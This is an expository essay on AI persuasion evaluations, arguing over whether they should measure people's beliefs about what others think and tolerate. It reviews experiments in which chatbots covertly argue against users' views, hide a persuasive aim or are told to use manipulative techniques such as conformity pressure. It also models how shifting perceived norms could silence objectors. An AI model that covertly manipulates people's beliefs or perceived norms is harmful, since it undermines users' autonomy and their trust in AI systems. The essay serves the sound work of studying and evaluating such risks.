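# Measuring perceived norms and second-order beliefs in AI persuasion evaluations

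## What persuasion evaluations record and what second-order beliefs are

A persuasion evaluation tests how far an artificial intelligence (AI) system can change what people think or do. Most are randomised experiments in which some participants talk with the system and others do not. Nearly all persuasion evaluations record participants' own opinions or actions. Social psychologists have studied for a century another kind of belief that a message might change: what people think others believe, approve of and will tolerate. Whether persuasion evaluations should also record these beliefs is an open question, and discussing it requires several terms that are easy to confuse.

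### How a persuasion evaluation works

For example, researchers might recruit a few thousand adults and ask them how acceptable it is for a shop to refuse to serve people because they belong to a minority group, from 0 (never acceptable) to 100 (always acceptable). A computer then randomly assigns each participant to a treatment or control group. People in the treatment group talk with an AI system instructed to argue that refusal is acceptable, while people in the control group have no persuasive conversation. Everyone then answers the same question again.

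The treatment effect is the average final answer in the treatment group minus the average final answer in the control group. If those averages are 31 and 24, the effect is 7 percentage points. Because participants were assigned at random, the groups should differ on average only in the conversation. Anything else that changes answers, such as a news story or second thoughts on seeing the question twice, should affect both groups alike. Researchers use the answers from before the conversation mainly to make the estimate more precise, by adjusting for the wide differences in where people started.

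Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments of this kind with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom and 707 political issues. Participants rated a set of three statements about one issue, exchanged an average of seven turns with an AI model over about nine minutes, and rated the statements again. The average effect was 9.4 points on the attitude scale. This doesn't directly show how many people changed sides, because everyone may have moved a little or a few people may have moved a long way. One of the eight strategies the researchers gave the models was to show that other people, especially similar or important ones, agree with the stance. Participants then rated their own agreement, as they did under every other strategy. Some newer experiments measure actions as well as attitudes. In *Artificial intelligence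 can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), for example, participants could sign a petition.

### Own attitudes and beliefs about others

A person's own attitude is what that person thinks about the issue. Researchers also call it a first-order belief. For the shop example the question might read: *In your own view, how acceptable is it for a shop to refuse to serve people because they belong to this group?*

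A second-order belief is a belief about what other people believe. A survey can measure one by asking, *"Out of every 100 adults in this town, how many would say in private that such a refusal is acceptable?"* The words "adults in this town" specify the reference group, the people whose views the question is about. Without them, one respondent may think of her neighbours and another of the whole country, and their answers will not be comparable. The question specifies "in private" because what people say in public may differ from what they think. Unlike the question about a person's own attitude, this one has a correct answer, which researchers can estimate by polling adults in the town.

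Perceived norms are a person's beliefs about what others in a group do or approve of. *Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance to Reduce Alcohol Use Among College Students* (Schroeder and Prentice, 1998) uses the standard distinction between descriptive norms, which concern what people do, and injunctive norms, which concern what they approve or disapprove of. A descriptive question would be *Out of every 100 shops in this town, how many have turned away people from this group in the past year?* An injunctive question would be *Out of every 100 adults in this town, how many would approve of a shop owner who did this?* The answers can differ widely. If people from the group hardly ever shop in the town, refusals will be rare no matter how many residents would approve of them.

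On a moral issue like this one, the injunctive norm and the second-order belief are almost the same. Gavrilets, Karl and Gelfand (2026) treat them as one quantity in the mathematical model in *The cultural evolution of pluralistic ignorance*, using a person's belief about the average attitude in the population to represent the injunctive norm. The two differ on factual matters. For example, a guess about how many residents think the law permits refusal is a second-order belief, but it isn't a guess about what residents approve of.

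Expected tolerance is how far a person thinks others would accept an act or statement without objecting to or punishing it. *If a shop in this town put up a sign refusing to serve this group, how many of every 100 adults would carry on shopping there and say nothing?* People often tolerate things they dislike, so a resident could reasonably guess that 80 in 100 neighbours disapprove of the sign and that 70 in 100 would do nothing about it. A similar question can be asked about someone who speaks up: *If a customer objected aloud, how many of the other customers would hold it against her?* Gavrilets and colleagues treat tolerance as a feature of whole societies, contrasting "tight" cultures, where norms are rigid and people suffer for dissenting, with "loose" ones, where people tolerate deviation.

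### Pluralistic ignorance and projection

Pluralistic ignorance occurs when many members of a group misjudge what most of the group privately think. In an extreme case, most members hold one view but believe that most hold the opposite. The example below uses invented answers from five residents whose opinions are representative of their town.

| Resident | Own attitude: is refusing service acceptable? | Estimate: how many of every 100 residents find it acceptable? |
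|---|---|---|
| A | No | 55 |
| B | No | 60 |
| C | No | 60 |
| D | No | 65 |
| E | Yes | 80 |
| Whole group | 20 in 100 say yes | Average estimate: 64 |

Four of the five residents reject the practice, but all five think most of the town accepts it, so residents A to D each believe they are in the minority.

The table also shows projection, the habit of inferring others' views from one's own. Resident E, who accepts refusal, gives the highest estimate, while the four who reject it average 60. Projection produces what psychologists call the false consensus effect. A group can show both this effect and pluralistic ignorance, though the two may look like opposites. *A century of pluralistic ignorance* (2023), a review of the field, distinguishes them statistically. False consensus is a positive correlation between people's own positions and their estimates of others' positions, and pluralistic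 ignorance is a gap between the group's true average and the average its members perceive. Researchers calculate both from people's answers about their own attitudes and about other people's, so neither needs its own survey question.

Gavrilets and colleagues write projection into a rule for how second-order beliefs change over time. Leaving out a term for material benefits, the rule is:

new estimate of others = old estimate + α × (own attitude − old estimate) + β × (observed behaviour − old estimate)

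Here α is the strength of projection and β the strength of learning from what other people visibly do. Attitudes run from −1 (refusal is plainly wrong) to +1 (refusal is plainly acceptable). Observed behaviour includes only people who act or speak. Suppose that in a town of 100 adults, 6 publicly defend refusal, 2 publicly oppose it and 92 keep quiet. Observed behaviour is then (6 − 2) / (6 + 2) = +0.5, which looks like solid support because the silent residents are left out. Suppose also that one resident has an attitude of −0.8 and no idea what others think, so her initial estimate is 0. With α at 0.1 and β at 0.3 (again invented), her new estimate is −0.08 + 0.15 = +0.07. She has begun to think that the town leans towards accepting refusal, although she opposes it herself and nobody has lied to her.

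The rule is theoretical and its cultural settings are stylised, but it points to a complication for any evaluation. If a conversation changes a person's own attitude, projection alone should shift her estimate of others' attitudes somewhat in the same direction, even if the AI system never mentioned other people.

To detect pluralistic ignorance, researchers have to ask people both what they think and what they believe others think. *The Illusion of Disapproval*, a study of attitudes to tattooed teachers, argues that studies measuring only perceived norms can show that those perceptions have effects, but not whether they are accurate. Researchers often subtract each person's own rating from the rating they attribute to others. *I Want to but I Won't*, a study of paternity leave in Japan, raises a problem with that score. On a scale where 4 means "slightly positive" and 6 "strongly positive",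 someone who answers 6 for himself and 4 for others gets a difference of −2. Someone who answers 4 for himself and 2 for others gets the same score, but only this second person believes that most people hold the opposite view to his own.

People can also err in either direction when they estimate how many others hold an opinion. *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change* compares real and perceived opinion in 11 countries. People underestimated the share of their compatriots who consider climate change mainly human-caused in seven countries (by 12.3 percentage points in Brazil, for example) and overestimated it in the other four (by 17.3 points in China, for example). But Chinese respondents underestimated, by 29.1 points, the share who consider it partly human-caused, so the direction of the error depended on the opinion being estimated, even within one country.

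### Common knowledge

Suppose a newspaper polled the town in the table and mailed the result to each household in a sealed envelope. Every resident would know that 80 in 100 reject refusal, but not whether the neighbours had opened their envelopes, so a shopper who wanted to object might still expect to be the only one. If the mayor instead read the figure aloud at a meeting that the whole town attended, it would become common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

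No questionnaire can cover the whole chain, but it can include a question one step beyond the second-order one: *Out of every 100 adults in this town, how many would guess that most people here find refusal unacceptable?* A low answer from someone who knows the poll result would mean that the fact has spread but is not yet common knowledge.

People can also treat a false claim as something everybody knows. *The Paradox of Social Interaction* describes students at a party who all take it as "common ground" that students there like to drink heavily, though each would rather not. A frank conversation might reveal that they would all prefer table tennis or a film, but each student may instead adjust what they say to fit the consensus they expect.

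### Where the idea came from

In his 1924 textbook *Social Psychology*, Floyd Allport described an "impression of universality", in which people act on attitudes they assume everyone in their community shares. He added that the impression grows stronger when people gather in meetings. Allport and his student Daniel Katz introduced the term "pluralistic ignorance" in a 1931 book. *A century of pluralistic ignorance* recounts that Katz had surveyed college students and found that most white fraternity members claimed no personal objection to admitting racial minorities, yet consistently voted against admitting them. Those in favour of admission believed that they were outnumbered. This is close to the pattern in the table, except that Katz had only the students' word for their private views, and some may have claimed to be more tolerant than they were.

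The most familiar modern example is Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller's four studies of student drinking at Princeton University, published in 1993. Students rated themselves as less comfortable with drinking on campus than the average student and their own friends. They also overestimated how uniformly their peers supported drinking. Over a semester, the men's attitudes shifted towards the norm they had misperceived, while the women's did not. Students who mistakenly thought their views differed from those of their peers showed signs of alienation from the university.

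Schroeder and Prentice put the same two questions to entering students a few years later. One asked "How comfortable are you with students' drinking habits?" and the other asked the same about the average Princeton student, both on a scale from 1 to 11. The averages were 6.98 for the students themselves and 7.76 for the average student. The gap is modest, and both figures are above the midpoint of 6. The students thought their peers were somewhat more comfortable with drinking than they were themselves, but they did not privately oppose it while imagining that everyone else favoured it. Much of what researchers report as pluralistic ignorance is a difference of degree like this one, and a full reversal like the one in the table is a special case.

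### Why the question arises for persuasion

These beliefs interest researchers because what people think others accept may lead them to take part in a collective harm or keep quiet about it. *Whose Norms, Whose Prejudice?*, a study of new secondary school classes, cites correlational research in which people expressed prejudice in line with what they thought was acceptable in their reference groups, and notes that such perceptions are rarely accurate. *I Want to but I Won't* describes research in which elementary school pupils who saw a larger gap between their own attitude and other children's joined in bullying more and defended victims less. This is also a correlation, and the causation could run the other way, since a child who bullies has a motive to believe that the others approve.

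Bibb Latané and John Darley, who studied why groups of onlookers fail to help in emergencies, argued that each onlooker hides his alarm to avoid looking foolish, sees the others looking calm, and concludes that they see nothing wrong. Customers who silently watch a shopkeeper turn someone away could make the same mistake about each other. Isenberg and Brauer (2024) suggest that news coverage may add to the mistake, because frequent reports of discrimination, with little said about widespread support for diversity, lead audiences to think that most Americans care little about it.

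Suppose an AI system tells the residents of a town, in thousands of separate conversations, that hardly anyone there minds when a shop refuses to serve the minority. Some residents might still think refusal is wrong but stop objecting to it, or start turning customers away themselves. Their answers to the own-attitude question would not change. A field experiment with a radio drama in Rwanda is the best-known test of whether media can change people's behavior without changing their own attitudes. Researchers would need to establish how often AI systems have this effect and whether survey questions can detect it.

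## The case for measuring people's own attitudes and actions

Some researchers would argue that a persuasion evaluation can leave out people's beliefs about what others think, because a person's own attitude is the right thing to measure. Others would argue that behaviour matters more, and that a count of what people do already includes any effect that works through those beliefs. The two arguments are hard to combine, because the best recent evidence for counting actions also suggests that attitudes predict actions poorly.

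### Own attitudes as the outcome

The attitude questions in these experiments are short. In 2025 Hackenburg and colleagues showed each participant a policy statement, such as that the UK should cut its carbon emissions to zero by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more. Participants rated on three sliders whether they supported the policy, thought it a bad idea and expected good consequences from it. After the second rating, they explained any change in their own words and said how enjoyable and informative the conversation had been. None of the questions were about what other people thought of the policy.

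People can answer questions about their own attitudes and actions without guessing about strangers, and researchers don't have to choose a reference group or poll it to find the right answer. These questions also suit one of the main worries about AI persuasion, that it might swing elections. Because voting is secret, a woman who wrongly thinks her whole town supports one party can still vote for the other without her neighbours knowing.

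If AI conversations changed people's estimates of others' views only through projection, evaluators could predict the change from the attitude data and would gain little by asking people for those estimates.

The main practical advantage is that a single scale makes very different persuaders comparable. The 2025 experiments covered 19 models, the largest trained with more than 10,000 times as much computation as the smallest. A tenfold increase in computation was associated with about 1.6 more points of persuasion. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, apparently equal in size but with different later training, scored 11.8 and 8.6 points. A 200-word message from GPT-4o moved people by 6.1 points, and a conversation with it moved them by 2.9 points more. Giving the model personal information about the participant added only 0.4 points. Hackenburg and colleagues concluded from these figures that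 later training and prompting matter more than size or personalisation, which helps in deciding which systems to worry about.

Other teams have since used the same kind of measure. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared seven leading models in two survey experiments with 19,145 people. The models outperformed standard campaign advertisements, with Anthropic's Claude models the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reused 60 policy stances from the 2025 experiments, chosen because AI had strongly shifted opinion on them. Participants who first saw a card disclosing the chatbot's persuasive intent and exact instructions changed their attitudes less than a control group on all 60, by an estimated 2 points or more on each. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention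 helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested a general warning on 3,208 people, again with attitude questions before and after a conversation. An evaluator who introduced a new outcome would have no similar body of results to compare it with.

Researchers can also use the same scale to compare AI with people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports on 18,978 conversations from 6,923 people, some of whom talked with an AI system and some with a human persuader. Compared with a neutral chat, randomly recruited online workers moved attitudes by 4.7 points, winners of a persuasion tournament by 7.2, professional canvassers by 6.9 and elite competitive debaters by 8.3. The AI systems moved attitudes 4.6 points more than the debaters did and 5.9 points more than the canvassers did, even though the debaters had picked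 the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation.

The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters a tool for practising against the AI that had beaten them. The debaters improved slightly, to 9.7 points, but still trailed the AI by 4.1. The AI's lead disappeared only when the researchers limited the AI to writing messages of human length at human speed. This cut its output from about 37 checkable claims per conversation to about 12. Across all the human and AI conditions, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Measuring attitudes therefore helped the researchers identify a likely reason for the AI's advantage as well as its size.

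Any before-and-after question is open to a demand effect, in which participants change their answers because they guess what the researcher wants. To address this, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people from the expert comparison again in September 2026. Among the 2,782 who rated their attitudes a second time, five to ten months after the conversation, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers argue that people who had only been trying to please them would be unlikely to show an effect months later. This is a fair argument about the 1.9 points that remained, but the 11 points that faded could reflect ordinary forgetting, demand effects or both. The 2025 experiments found a slower decline over a shorter period, with 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect still present after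 a month.

Attitude measures can also show when persuasion has little effect. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. One group's chatbot covertly argued against the user's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. A second group had an ordinary chatbot, and a third had an ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation. The eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, those effects correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points.

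Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, since a chatbot can't force anyone to sit through a persuasive conversation. This is also a reason for caution about adding new outcomes. The largest error in existing evaluations may be how much persuasion they expose people to, and asking people what their neighbours think wouldn't correct that. Still, the attitude figures don't show whether weeks of passing remarks can change what users regard as a normal opinion.

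### An instruction to show that others agree

A computer assigned the eight strategies in the 2025 experiments at random, so the instruction to show that others agree directly tests social persuasion. The table shows how each strategy compares with the plainest instruction, averaged over all the experiments.

| Strategy | Instruction to the model | Difference in persuasion (points) |
|---|---|---|
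| Information | Lead with new facts and evidence | +2.29 |
| Mega | Choose freely among the other strategies | +1.37 |
| Debate | Build a forceful case from many kinds of argument | +1.26 |
| Norms | Show that the stance fits what the user's community thinks | +0.04 |
| Basic | Be as persuasive as possible | 0 (baseline) |
| Storytelling | Use personal stories | −0.02 |
| Moral reframing | Connect the stance to the user's moral values | −0.78 |
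| Deep canvassing | Draw out the user's views before arguing | −1.53 |

The norms instruction told the model to establish that it and the user belonged to the same community, describe how others there might see the issue and, where possible, quote statistics on local support. The model was also told to mention endorsements from respected figures and stress that the stance was gaining support. These conversations changed people's minds by around 8.4 points relative to the control group, but conversations with a model given only the basic instruction had almost exactly the same effect. The estimated difference was 0.04 points, with a margin of about half a point either way. In the separate rounds of conversations, the difference was +0.54, +0.21, +0.32 and −0.91, and only the last was distinguishable from zero, though barely.

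In the third experiment, models with the norms instruction made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 4 for models with the basic instruction. Across all the strategies, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion. At that rate, eight extra claims would add more than 2 points, yet the norms conversations in that experiment were 0.9 points *less* persuasive. This estimate is rough because it comes from comparing a handful of strategies, but it suggests that whatever the models asserted under the norms instruction did less to change people's own minds than facts about the policy itself.

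A defender of current practice can reasonably take this as evidence that telling people what others think is a weak way to persuade them. It is weaker evidence that such conversations have no other effect. Participants may not have believed a chatbot's account of local opinion, or they may have believed it, concluded that most of their neighbours supported the policy, and kept their own view. The second would be a substantial change in second-order beliefs, but the attitude sliders would have registered the same 0.04 points in either case.

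### Actions as the outcome

Someone who cares about behaviour can accept all this and still see no need for a question about norms. Suppose that a conversation with an AI system can affect what a person does by changing her own attitude, by changing what she thinks others approve of, or in some other way, such as by reminding her to act. If the effects simply add up, then:

effect on action = (a × b) + (c × d) + e

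Here *a* is the change in her own attitude, and *b* is how much her behaviour responds to each point of that change. *c* is the change in the norm she perceives, and *d* is how much her behaviour responds to each point of that change. *e* covers everything else. An experimenter who randomly assigns conversations and counts actions estimates the whole sum without knowing its parts. If an AI system leads shopkeepers to turn away a minority because they think the town will tolerate it, refusals will increase, whatever the shopkeepers say about their own views. A measure of perceived norms might help explain the increase, but the evaluation could detect the harm without it.

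*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* reports the largest test so far of AI's effect on political action, two experiments that gathered 17,950 responses from 14,779 adults in the UK. Each participant was assigned one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as facial recognition, child poverty and the treatment of mother pigs. In the treatment group, an AI model spent about seven minutes trying to persuade the participant to sign, with instructions not to reveal that aim. People in the control group chatted with a model about a neutral topic, such as recycling. Everyone then had the chance to sign. Signing took some commitment, because participants had to enter their full name and email address on a separate website and agree to receive campaign updates. The researchers counted people as having signed only if they completed every step.

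In the first experiment, with 8,000 participants, the persuasive conversations raised the share who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points. They also raised donations to the organisation behind the petition by 4.9% of participants' bonus for taking part. Participants could also do a dull task, clicking on a screen up to 100 times to raise money for the organisation. The conversations added an average of 2.3 clicks, but this effect lost statistical significance when the researchers left out the petition on child poverty. In the second experiment, with 9,950 responses and newer models, the share who signed rose by 19.7 points. Support for the petitions rose by a modest 0.15 standard deviations.

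The researchers then checked whether the conversations that changed attitudes most also produced the most signatures. They correlated the two effects across conditions, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect positive one. The correlation was 0.05 across the first experiment's 15 persuasive conditions, which combined five models with three kinds of conversation, and 0.18 across the second experiment's eight conditions, one for each persuasion strategy.

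These correlations are imprecise despite the large samples, because each condition supplies only one data point. By a standard approximation, a correlation of 0.18 across eight conditions is compatible with a true value from about −0.6 to 0.8. For the 15 conditions of the first experiment, the range is about −0.5 to 0.5. The strategies in the second experiment also increased signatures by similar amounts, from 16.2 to 23.7 percentage points, which left little variation for attitudes to predict. So the experiments found no evidence of a relationship, but they can't exclude a fairly strong one.

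A comparison between strategies is more convincing. In the second experiment, giving people facts about the issue was among the best of the eight strategies at changing attitudes and the worst at producing signatures. The strategy that produced the most signatures let the model choose among all the others, and the one that produced the second most helped participants plan when and how they would act. In the first experiment, facts about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, against 0.07 for other instructions, but the effects on signing were almost equal, at 12 and 13 points. Conditions in which participants said they had learned more also changed attitudes more (a correlation of 0.87 in the first experiment) but didn't produce more signatures (−0.15).

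This is a problem for the first defence. The number of factual claims explained nearly all the differences in persuasiveness between human and AI persuaders, so an evaluator who relied on attitude scores would conclude that systems that make many factual claims are the ones that need monitoring. That conclusion may be wrong if the aim is to predict what people will do after talking with an AI system.

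The conversations changed attitudes mainly among participants who didn't already support the petition, but the extra signatures came mainly from existing supporters, defined as people who rated their support above 5 on a 7-point scale before the conversation. A participant who chose 7 both before and after adds nothing to the attitude effect, but she may still have signed because of the conversation. The analysis was exploratory, meaning that the researchers hadn't committed to it in advance, although they checked that the pattern wasn't simply due to supporters having no room left on the scale.

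The experiments don't show that norms caused this pattern, although advocates of measuring perceived norms do expect AI to change people's behaviour without changing their private views. A supporter who hadn't yet signed may only have needed a reminder, a link and a reason to do it now. None of the eight strategies in the second experiment appealed to what other people think, though the 2025 experiments had included one that did. In the formula, *e* could account for the whole effect.

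Donations in the expert comparison lead to a similar conclusion. After talking with an AI system or a canvasser from a firm that used to raise money for Save the Children, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The AI increased donations by 21.3 pence per person, and the canvassers increased them by 6.6 pence. Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants about seven possible reasons for giving, such as emotion, anticipated regret and information about what a donation achieves, but not about the belief that other people give. When participants faced a new donation decision about four and a half months later, the researchers could no longer detect any effect of either the AI or the canvassers.

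### Google DeepMind's evaluation

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) measured both attitudes and actions. The Google DeepMind team tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro model in nine studies on public policy, personal finance and health, with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants first rated their opinion, for instance of a policy, from 0 to 100. About a third then talked with a model instructed to use manipulative techniques in pursuit of a hidden goal, another third talked with a model that had the goal but no such instructions, and the rest read cards that argued for one side. Because the cards were one-sided too, the studies measured how much more effective the AI was than a biased text, a stricter comparison than the neutral chats used elsewhere.

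The evaluation has two measures of belief, and each participant counts towards only one of them. Participants who started on the opposite side from the model could "flip" by crossing the midpoint of 50. Those who started at 50 or on the model's side could "strengthen" their belief by moving further in its direction. Moving from 49 to 51 therefore counts as a flip, while moving from 10 to 49 doesn't. The measures are easy to interpret, but they discard much of the information in the scale.

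Each subject area also had two measures of behaviour. In the policy studies, participants could anonymously sign a petition and donate part of a bonus (3 dollars, 3 pounds or 180 rupees) to an invented non-profit organisation. In the finance studies, they could ask to see an adviser and invest a further bonus according to the strategy they had chosen. The health studies offered a consultation with an adviser and a trial of an invented food supplement. The researchers told everyone the truth at the end.

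On public policy, both versions of the AI were better than the cards at flipping beliefs, strengthening them and getting signatures, but the groups didn't differ significantly in donations. The AI did best in finance, where it also led people to invest more often. It was least effective in health, where the version without manipulative instructions strengthened beliefs less than the cards did. In the health and policy studies, participants in India were more willing to act than those in other countries, even though fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. This again suggests that attitudes and actions need separate measures.

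Of the evaluations described here, this one comes closest to dealing with perceived norms, because the researchers also checked the model's messages for "social conformity pressure". This was one of eight manipulative techniques that a second AI system looked for in each message from the policy studies. The others included appeals to guilt, appeals to fear and false urgency. At least one technique appeared in 30.3% of messages from the model with manipulative instructions and in 8.8% of messages from the other version. More manipulation didn't reliably mean more influence. On public policy the two versions had similar effects, and appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less change in belief and behaviour.

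A tally of conformity pressure shows that the model appealed to what others think, but not whether the participant's idea of what others think changed. In their main text, Akbulut and colleagues describe outcomes for participants' own beliefs, actions, impressions of the model, and familiarity with and trust in AI, but not for perceived norms.

The petition task also can't detect people going along with something they privately reject, which is the kind of behaviour that misperceived norms would produce. Participants saw only a petition that matched the opinion they had just expressed, so someone who opposed a policy but now thought that everyone else supported it couldn't sign in its favour. This design makes sense if the aim is to find out whether people will act on a changed opinion.

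Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that studying conversations between one person and one AI system only partly addresses the manipulation of groups or whole societies. Experiments in which several artificial agents pose as a majority come closer to addressing it. But evaluators don't need a group to measure perceived norms, because a participant who has talked alone with a chatbot can report what she now thinks her neighbours believe.

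### How developers' safety frameworks treat persuasion

Results like these can influence how a company releases a model. Google first published some of the DeepMind findings in the model card for Gemini 3 Pro and in a report under its Frontier Safety Framework, its policy for identifying dangerous capabilities and deciding what precautions they require. Google had added harmful manipulation to the framework in September 2025. This category covers models that someone could misuse to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, likely causing severe harm.

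In April 2025, by contrast, OpenAI stopped treating persuasion as a category of risk in its Preparedness Framework, which plays a similar role. The company said it would deal with persuasion through rules for its models' behaviour, limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Akbulut and colleagues also mention documents from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI that refer to manipulation or related ideas, and remark that standards for evaluating it are still at an early stage.

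European rules give developers a reason to focus on outcomes. The EU's AI Act prohibits certain manipulative techniques only if they cause significant harm or are likely to, and the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI also defines harmful manipulation mainly by its results. The DeepMind team also counts an attempt to bypass someone's reasoning as a harm in itself, even if it fails.

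This framework could include second-order beliefs, since "beliefs and behaviour" could cover what a person believes about her neighbours as well as what she believes about a policy. But when the DeepMind team first used it, on Gemini 3 Pro, they took "belief" to mean the participant's own opinion of a policy, an investment or a supplement.

### What private acts in a paid survey can miss

The argument for counting actions depends on counting them in a setting that resembles the one of interest. The formula shows why. Suppose an AI system convinces people that 20 more of every 100 neighbours would put up with a shop that refuses to serve a minority, so that *c* is 20. Suppose also that when neighbours are watching, each point of perceived acceptance raises a shopkeeper's chance of refusing someone by 0.3 percentage points. The effect that runs through norms is then 20 × 0.3, or 6 percentage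 points. Now put the same person alone at a computer, deciding whether to give some of a £1 bonus to charity. She has no neighbours to please or offend, *d* may be close to zero, and 20 × 0 is 0. The experiment would correctly find no effect on donations, and its authors might wrongly conclude that there would be none in the shop. (These numbers are invented.)

People sometimes follow a norm when nobody is watching, so *d* needn't be zero in private. They may take the majority's view as a sign of what is sensible, or feel guilty about departing from it. But people acting in private don't have to fear what others will do or say, and that fear is the part of the process that expected tolerance describes. Most of the acts in these evaluations were private. In the DeepMind studies, participants signed anonymously, and the most they could lose was a small bonus. Donations to Save the Children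 came out of £1, in an online study among strangers.

The petitions in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* were a harder test. People gave their real names to real campaigns, and some of the causes were contentious, such as allowing people who seek asylum to work. But a signatory's workmates are unlikely to see a name on a campaign's website, and asking the government to protect trees would put few friendships at risk. The researchers describe the acts as relatively undemanding and caution that participants were paid to attend to an AI system. They suggest that future work study more consequential behaviour, such as vaccination.

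A supporter of the behavioural approach might answer that evaluators should choose better actions to measure, such as posting an opinion under one's own name where colleagues will see it, or objecting aloud when someone in a group says something offensive. Such tests would be worth having, and if they reliably detected the effects of perceived norms, the case for a separate question would be weaker. But they would cost much more than a survey, and each would apply mainly to the audience involved, since a remark that is safe in one office may be risky in another.

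Ethics also limits this approach. Akbulut and colleagues point out that researchers can't justify causing real harm to participants, so they used small stakes and invented organisations. Nobody could responsibly have a chatbot persuade shopkeepers to turn customers away in order to count how many were refused. For the most serious outcomes, evaluators will have to measure something earlier in the causal chain that they can measure safely. People's own attitudes are one candidate, but the petition experiments give reason to doubt how well they predict action. Beliefs about what others accept are another, particularly for acts that people will attempt only if they expect enough others to join in or let it happen.

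## The case for also measuring what people think others believe and will tolerate

Objecting aloud when someone harasses a stranger is an act of this kind. Whether a bystander objects depends partly on what he thinks of harassment and partly on whether he expects the people around him to back him up or turn on him. The case for measuring perceived norms rests on acts like this one, and it has four steps:

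1. People do some things, and hold back from others, because of the approval or punishment they expect.
2. Those expectations can be wrong.
3. A message can change the expectations while leaving people's own attitudes alone.
4. An evaluation that records only own attitudes will then report no effect, even if behaviour has changed.

There is plenty of evidence that expectations can be wrong, sometimes by a wide margin. *Rational Ritual* (Chwe, 2001) cites a 1972 survey in which 15% of white Americans favoured racial segregation, but 72% believed that most white people in their area favoured it. If the 15% is right, at most about 30% of white Americans could have lived in areas where most white people favoured segregation, so at least 42% were mistaken. Some respondents may have hidden their support for segregation from the interviewer, which would make the error smaller. The other steps are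 harder to establish, and an invented example helps to show what they involve.

### A town of 100 residents

In a town of 100 people, 70 oppose harassment and 30 don't mind it. Each of the 70 speaks up when they see it, but only if they think at least half of the others oppose it too. At first they all estimate that 65% do, which is slightly too low. Then a radio programme presents harassment as something the town has always laughed off, and their estimate falls to 40%.

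| | Before the broadcast | After the broadcast |
|---|---|---|
| Residents who oppose harassment | 70 | 70 |
| Their estimate of the share who oppose it | 65% | 40% |
| Share each needs before he will object | 50% | 50% |
| Residents who object in public | 70 | 0 |

An evaluator who asked residents only for their own views would find that the broadcast had no effect, and would miss a 25-point drop in their estimates of their neighbours' views. The silence may then keep the mistake going, because residents who look for signs that their neighbours mind harassment will no longer see any.

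All 70 fall silent only because they have the same estimate and need the same share. If the shares they needed were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, about 46 would object before the broadcast and 28 after it. In the original town, a fall from 51% to 49% would silence all 70, but a larger fall from 65% to 55% would silence nobody. Behaviour therefore doesn't change at a fixed rate as perceived norms change.

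### Granovetter's thresholds

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter defined a person's "threshold" as the number or proportion of others who must do something before that person will do it too. At that point, the benefits to that person begin to outweigh the drawbacks.

Mark Granovetter imagined 100 people milling around in a square, each with a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with a threshold of 1, and the two of them bring in the third, until all 100 are rioting. If the person whose threshold is 1 is replaced by someone whose threshold is 2, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody joins in. The two crowds are almost identical, with average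 thresholds of 49.5 and 49.51.

Granovetter's general rule is

r(t + 1) = F[r(t)]

where r(t) is the share of the crowd rioting at time t, and F(x) is the share of people whose threshold is x or lower. If 60% are rioting now, everyone with a threshold of 60% or less will be rioting next, and the riot stops growing when F(r) = r. Small differences matter in less contrived crowds too. When thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25, the final number of rioters creeps up to about 6 as the curve widens, then jumps to nearly 100 once the standard deviation passes about 12.2.

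People can join in once enough others have, even when doing so goes against their own values. Granovetter cites interviews with delinquent boys, most of whom didn't think crime was right or even much want to commit it, but none of them could admit this without losing status. A survey of their own attitudes would have made them look fairly law-abiding.

Whose behaviour a person sees also matters, because friends can influence him more than strangers do. Suppose a man with a threshold of 50% sees 48 people in a crowd of 100 rioting. He has 20 friends in the crowd, 15 of whom are rioting, and each friend influences him as much as two strangers would. He reacts as if 63 out of 120 people, or 52.5%, were rioting, so he joins. A survey question about "adults in this town" could therefore miss a change in what he believes about his friends.

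Most of Granovetter's analysis assumes that people can see how many others have acted. He recognised that they may misjudge the number, for instance if villagers who have adopted birth control keep quiet about it. The economist Timur Kuran made people's expectations about how many others would act central to his theory.

### Kuran's preference falsification

In September 1977, 16 months before the Shah left Iran, a CIA study described the country as an island of stability. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, Kuran (1989) set out to explain why revolutions like Iran's surprise almost everyone, including their leaders. He distinguished a person's private preference, the position they would take in a secret ballot, from the public preference they convey to others. Preference falsification is conveying a preference that differs from the private one.

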